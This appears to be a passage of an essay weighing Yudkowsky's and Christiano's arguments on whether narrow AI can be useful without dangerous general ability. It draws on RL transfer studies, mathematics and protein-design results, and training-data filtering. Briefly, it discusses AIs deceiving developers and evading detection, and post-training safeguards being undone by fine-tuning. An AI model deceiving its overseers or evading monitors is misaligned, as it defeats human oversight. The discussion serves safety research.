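If Christiano is right, point 7 matters much less. Even if Yudkowsky is correct that no weak AI could end the danger in one step, people might still end it through many small steps, provided the steps add up fast enough. But if attacking is much easier than defending, a hostile AI needs to find only one weakness that everyone else has missed, and many small improvements might not prevent that.

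Christiano also disagrees with point 11, Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would have to build nanotechnology using what it learned from safer tasks. Christiano expects developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects. People would do much of the work at first and less of it over time. In the molecular project, people might choose the experiments for the first few years while AI did nearly everything else. Their choices would give developers examples for training a planner, so no AI would have to go straight from easy tasks to the whole project.

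Choosing experiments is again the weak point. Finding out whether a line of experiments was worth pursuing may take months, so a system learning to choose them would get little of the quick feedback that Christiano relies on. Learning from people's past choices can partly make up for that, but a planner that learns only from those may not get much better than people at choosing.

Someone also has to check the results. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to something as difficult as alignment research. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He adds that developers could train AI reviewers by selecting those that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. This method wouldn't require the reviewers to want to help.

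Christiano's claim is clearly true of formal proofs, but less clearly true of ordinary research. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, even though Kempe was not trying to hide it. In the molecular project, a reviewer can easily confirm that an experiment would distinguish between the three listed explanations. But noticing that the true explanation is a fourth one takes about as much insight as coming up with it.

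### Handing alignment research to AI

Of the ways AI might reduce the danger, Christiano puts most weight on alignment research. He expects AI to become useful at suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes well before it can double the speed of AI research. By the time it can double that speed, he thinks it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, since it is unclear why AIs would solve alignment if people can't. But because AI would speed up work on alignment as well as on abilities, he rejects the argument that AI improving itself would quickly become lethal. He originally also wrote that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways, but he has since retracted that claim.

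Yudkowsky does not appear to have published a full reply to Drexler's report or Christiano's post. But he discussed this use of AI with Ngo in 2021, when Ngo suggested faster-than-human progress on alignment as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought that asking an AI to "solve alignment for us" would be even more dangerous than asking it to engineer nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If anyone could do that safely, he said, it would make more sense to carry out an easier pivotal act first.

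Ngo thought the task sounded fairly safe because it involved solving intellectual problems rather than achieving things in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, and that the danger lies in the subject matter. He argued that once a powerful mind has thought hard about certain subjects, it can easily find dangerous strategies. He expected that the first alignment method to work in practice, if any did, would be 98% about keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need to think about. This is close to Drexler's way of limiting services, but Yudkowsky meant restraining a system that could think about those subjects.

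Alignment research is therefore poorly suited to a narrow system. Unlike a chemistry planner, a system that studies how AIs might deceive their developers has to understand both people and AI, and whatever it learns about detecting deception is also useful for avoiding detection.

Yudkowsky did not think every AI with some general ability would be deadly. He told Ngo that one at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Christiano's forecast requires that a good deal of useful alignment work can be done before AI reaches the dangerous level, wherever that is. Some of this work has a clear measure of success, such as making a model deceive its users less often on a fixed set of tests. Other parts, such as judging which of two research proposals is more promising,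 have none. An AI could become very good at the measurable work and still be poor at choosing what to work on, just as the molecular project could have an excellent predictor but lack ideas for what to try next.

Christiano has also said that many kinds of limited systems could greatly accelerate research and development, but he doesn't claim that systems like AlphaFold would be enough. He wants aligned AI to write software, run factories, manage militaries and help enforce the law about as well as any unaligned AI could, and those jobs require general systems. If AI becomes a capable alignment researcher before it becomes dangerous, Christiano will have been right about the timing, but that researcher will almost certainly be a general system too.

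## Does current AI training produce narrow or general ability?

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in 2021 about whether abilities come in bundles, and much of their evidence from AI itself was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, but it could also translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

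Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was strong evidence against the view of Robin Hanson, an economist he had debated years earlier about the future of AI. Hanson expected developers to need separate training for many domains, with little learned in one carrying over to another. Yudkowsky had replied that people design cars although no part of the brain evolved for car design. GPT-3 generalised more than even Yudkowsky had predicted, and with a simpler design. Ngo agreed about Hanson, but thought GPT-3 was also some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because it could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. Ngo said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex environments before they could reason.

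Yudkowsky suspected that making GPT-3 bigger ("Stack More Layers alone") would not produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI, because GPT-3 worked by combining a great many shallow, memorised patterns.

Nobody tested that forecast cleanly, because developers built larger models but from 2024 also gave them a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. A real GPT-6 now exists and can work as an agent, but more layers alone did not produce it. Ngo's condition was partly met. Language models could reason a little before reinforcement learning, but afterwards they became much better at reasoning and better at pursuing a task over many steps.

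### The dispute over point 8

The post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a LessWrong user called lc, argues that point 8 "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. lc's evidence is that laboratories spend billions of dollars on training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) for particular skills such as software development. When they spend more on one skill, the model improves at that skill much faster than at everything else. lc grants some "cross-pollination" between skills, but not enough to justify Yudkowsky's word "readily". If lc is right, a laboratory might train a model to catch other models cheating on their tests without also teaching it to manipulate people.

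Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that people worried about AI would rather it were bad at software development, since that skill speeds up the building of more AI. He also said that Yudkowsky had never denied that chess programs exist. Habryka was taking the conditional reading, and he applied it to alignment research as well as to pivotal acts. He made the empirical claim that special training can push one skill only slightly beyond the frontier, so the best way to improve a model in one field is to improve it in all of them. Models trained to be good software engineers, he said, also become good lawyers.

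lc asked why, in that case, laboratories don't train mostly on mathematics, where problems are cheap to generate, and wait for the legal and programming skills to follow. Habryka's best guess was that the model would overfit, so that even its mathematics would stop improving without more varied training.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, sided more with lc, though he said this was hard to judge without numbers. He had thought there was some chance that reinforcement learning would generalise, as early training in following instructions had. After seeing OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, he concluded that it did not, and came to expect slightly slower progress towards AGI. He thought a laboratory that wanted its models to be better at mathematics now should buy more mathematics environments. Habryka agreed with that. He said his claim was that training determines which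 skills stand out within a generation of models, while most skills improve together from one generation to the next.

Another commenter, MinusGix, quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, explained why a laboratory buys so many reinforcement learning environments. Amodei said the goal was to get models to generalise, not to teach them every skill. He said early language models began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from all over the internet, and he expected the same to happen with reinforcement learning once the tasks were varied enough.

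The billions spent on training environments don't settle the argument, because a laboratory would buy hundreds of environments if each one taught only its own skill, but also if it hoped that variety would produce general skill. lc suspected that the laboratories had measured how much of the gain from software training carries over to other tasks, but they have published few such figures. Outside researchers have run similar experiments on smaller, openly available models.

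### Training one skill and testing the others

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, rewarding correct final answers. Until then, the model had only been through pretraining, in which it learned from general text. Its score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% on a competition math exam, from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. Even its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%.

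They trained another copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to the same mathematics problems. It did nearly as well on the exam, with 52.0%, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its average on the four low-reasoning tests fell to 21.1%. Its abilities narrowed, even though training on the same problems had broadened the other copy's.

In a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on mathematics problems raised a programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems contained almost no programming. The training helped much less with conversation. On a test that compares a model's replies with another model's, the mathematics-trained model won 29.9% of the time, while one trained on conversation won 61.2%.

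The conversation-trained model did almost as well at mathematics, scoring 79.2% on a standard test against 79.8%, up from 71.6% before either kind of training. Most of its gains in mathematics and programming appeared after training on only a thousand conversation prompts. That is hardly enough to teach mathematics, so the model had probably picked up the ability during pretraining, and almost any sensible reinforcement learning probably made it use that ability more reliably. *REASONING GYM* (2025) also reports that a small model trained on games stayed poor at them but improved by 21.8% at algebra.

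*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained models on six kinds of problem, one kind at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, even when they were trained on something else. They needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, tables and predicting a program's output, which are rarer in that text.

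Other researchers found much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. When the researchers trained models themselves, training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, finance or medicine. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) reports that training a model on simulated household chores raised its success rate at them by 47.2 percentage points, but lowered its success rate at finding products in a simulated online shop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

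Part of the disagreement may come from the models each team started with. Huan et al. and Yin et al. used models fresh from pretraining, which can gain a lot just by learning to set out an answer properly. In Huan et al.'s experiment, mathematics training raised a planning score from 10.7% to 65.4%, and a copy trained only to imitate solutions reached 68.6%, so the original model's low score was probably not due to poor planning. Hu et al. and Liu et al. started with models that had already been trained further and had fewer easy gains left. That would also fit Shah's impression of o1 and o3.

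It can't be the whole explanation, because *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports strong transfer in a model that had already received general tuning. The model was trained to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone raised its score on those sessions from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores on software projects and web searches rose by more than 11 points each. But all of these tasks involve predicting what a computer does next, so, like red and blue cars, they are much more alike than mathematics and law are.

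Yudkowsky's account predicts more transfer from harder training tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that training a model on problems selected for difficulty improved it in that field but reduced transfer to other fields. Liu and colleagues found that training in environments that required longer plans did less damage to other skills, and that a box-pushing puzzle did less damage than more realistic household chores. The other skills still mostly got worse. The largest model in any of these experiments had 35 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was close to a pivotal act. The researchers measured transfer to programming, science, shopping and conversation, but not to deception or seeking power, the abilities Yudkowsky worries about.

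Judging by these results, lc is right that "readily" overstates what reinforcement learning does, at least for distant skills. But the laboratories apply reinforcement learning to models that are already general, and most of that generality seems to come from pretraining. This differs somewhat from the mechanism Yudkowsky described, because language models gained much of their breadth before anyone trained them for a hard, useful task. Because the pretraining text covered nearly everything, someone who wanted a narrow system would have to restrict that text, as Yudkowsky's proposed exemption for biology would require.

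### Specialists and generalists at the same task

Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison of narrow and general systems. In July 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof had learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

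AlphaProof is quite close to the shallow prover that Yudkowsky had said his model of intelligence did not rule out, although DeepMind built it on top of a language model. General models soon caught up with it. In July 2025, a version of DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both were general models, and they worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit. DeepMind had given Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning, so Shah's advice to buy more mathematics environments still applied to a general model.

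The research results of 2026 went well beyond school contests. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells for all kinds of work.

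AI has thus made the dramatic progress in mathematics that Ngo asked about in 2021 without killing everyone, and his side can fairly claim that as a success. It shows that a system can be superhuman in at least one deep intellectual field without a catastrophe following. But the general models that overtook AlphaProof also write software and carry out long tasks on computers, so their success doesn't show that a system can have this mathematical ability without broader abilities.

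That breadth isn't much evidence either for Yudkowsky's expectation that skill at proving theorems would eventually spread. OpenAI and DeepMind trained their models on both mathematics and programming, so we can't tell from a finished model's range how much one skill contributed to the other.

Specialised models have been harder to replace in biology. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models still helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

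The difference probably has to do with data. Mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters in a proof, so a model can learn it from text. Much of the information about whether two proteins will bind is in measurements and genetic sequences, which protein models learn from directly. Narrow systems may therefore stay useful in biology for years. But in OpenAI's experiment a general model used them as tools, and the objection to point 7 works only if they make the general model unnecessary.

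### Leaving an ability out

Another way to get a safer system is to train a general one without certain knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this directly. The researchers removed documents on topics related to biological weapons from the pretraining text and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then checked what the models knew about those topics, whether the filtering had made them worse at anything else, and how hard it was to restore the missing knowledge.

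The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few dozen steps of such training.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. Most safety training leaves the unwanted ability in place and teaches the system to refuse to use it. Filtering the training data seems to bring a model closer to lacking the ability, while leaving it otherwise general. This is the best experimental evidence for the objection's first premise, that useful ability can come without dangerous ability.

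It applies to a limited kind of ability, though. The models lacked facts, but they could use the missing information when researchers gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. An agent with internet access could look up much of what its developers had left out. A far more capable model might also work out missing facts from the chemistry and biology it still had. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test this.

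Yudkowsky worries mostly about abilities that don't consist of facts, such as deception and long-term planning. Developers can find and delete the documents about a particular germ, but they can't isolate these abilities the same way, because examples of them appear throughout history, fiction, business correspondence and most other writing about people. A model trained without all of that writing would be something like a protein model.

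### Which kind developers choose

Whether narrow systems can be built is a separate question from whether developers will choose them when general ones are more useful. Habryka had said that laboratories train models on whatever sells and is easy to score. lc replied that this was a point about the laboratories' incentives, while Yudkowsky's claim was about what training can do.

It is often easy to make a model narrow. Liu and colleagues did so by accident when training on simulated household chores halved their model's success at online shopping. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, wanted to prevent this loss because developers train agents on a few kinds of task and customers then use them for many others. One remedy was to add irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions of the house. The model learned the chores just as well, and its success rate at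 online shopping was 23.8% instead of 15.2%.

A model can also become more general with almost no loss of specialized ability. Yin and colleagues replaced half of a model's mathematics training problems with conversations, and scored both with the same model of human preferences. The trained model's mathematics score fell from 78.8% to 78.6%, while its win rate in conversation rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. A company that sold only a mathematics model would lose most of its customers in exchange for a 0.2 percentage point gain in mathematics.

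Companies face less commercial pressure to include abilities that few customers want. A company can leave weapons biology out of its pretraining text and lose almost no business, but it can't do the same with programming, planning or understanding people, because its customers pay for those abilities.
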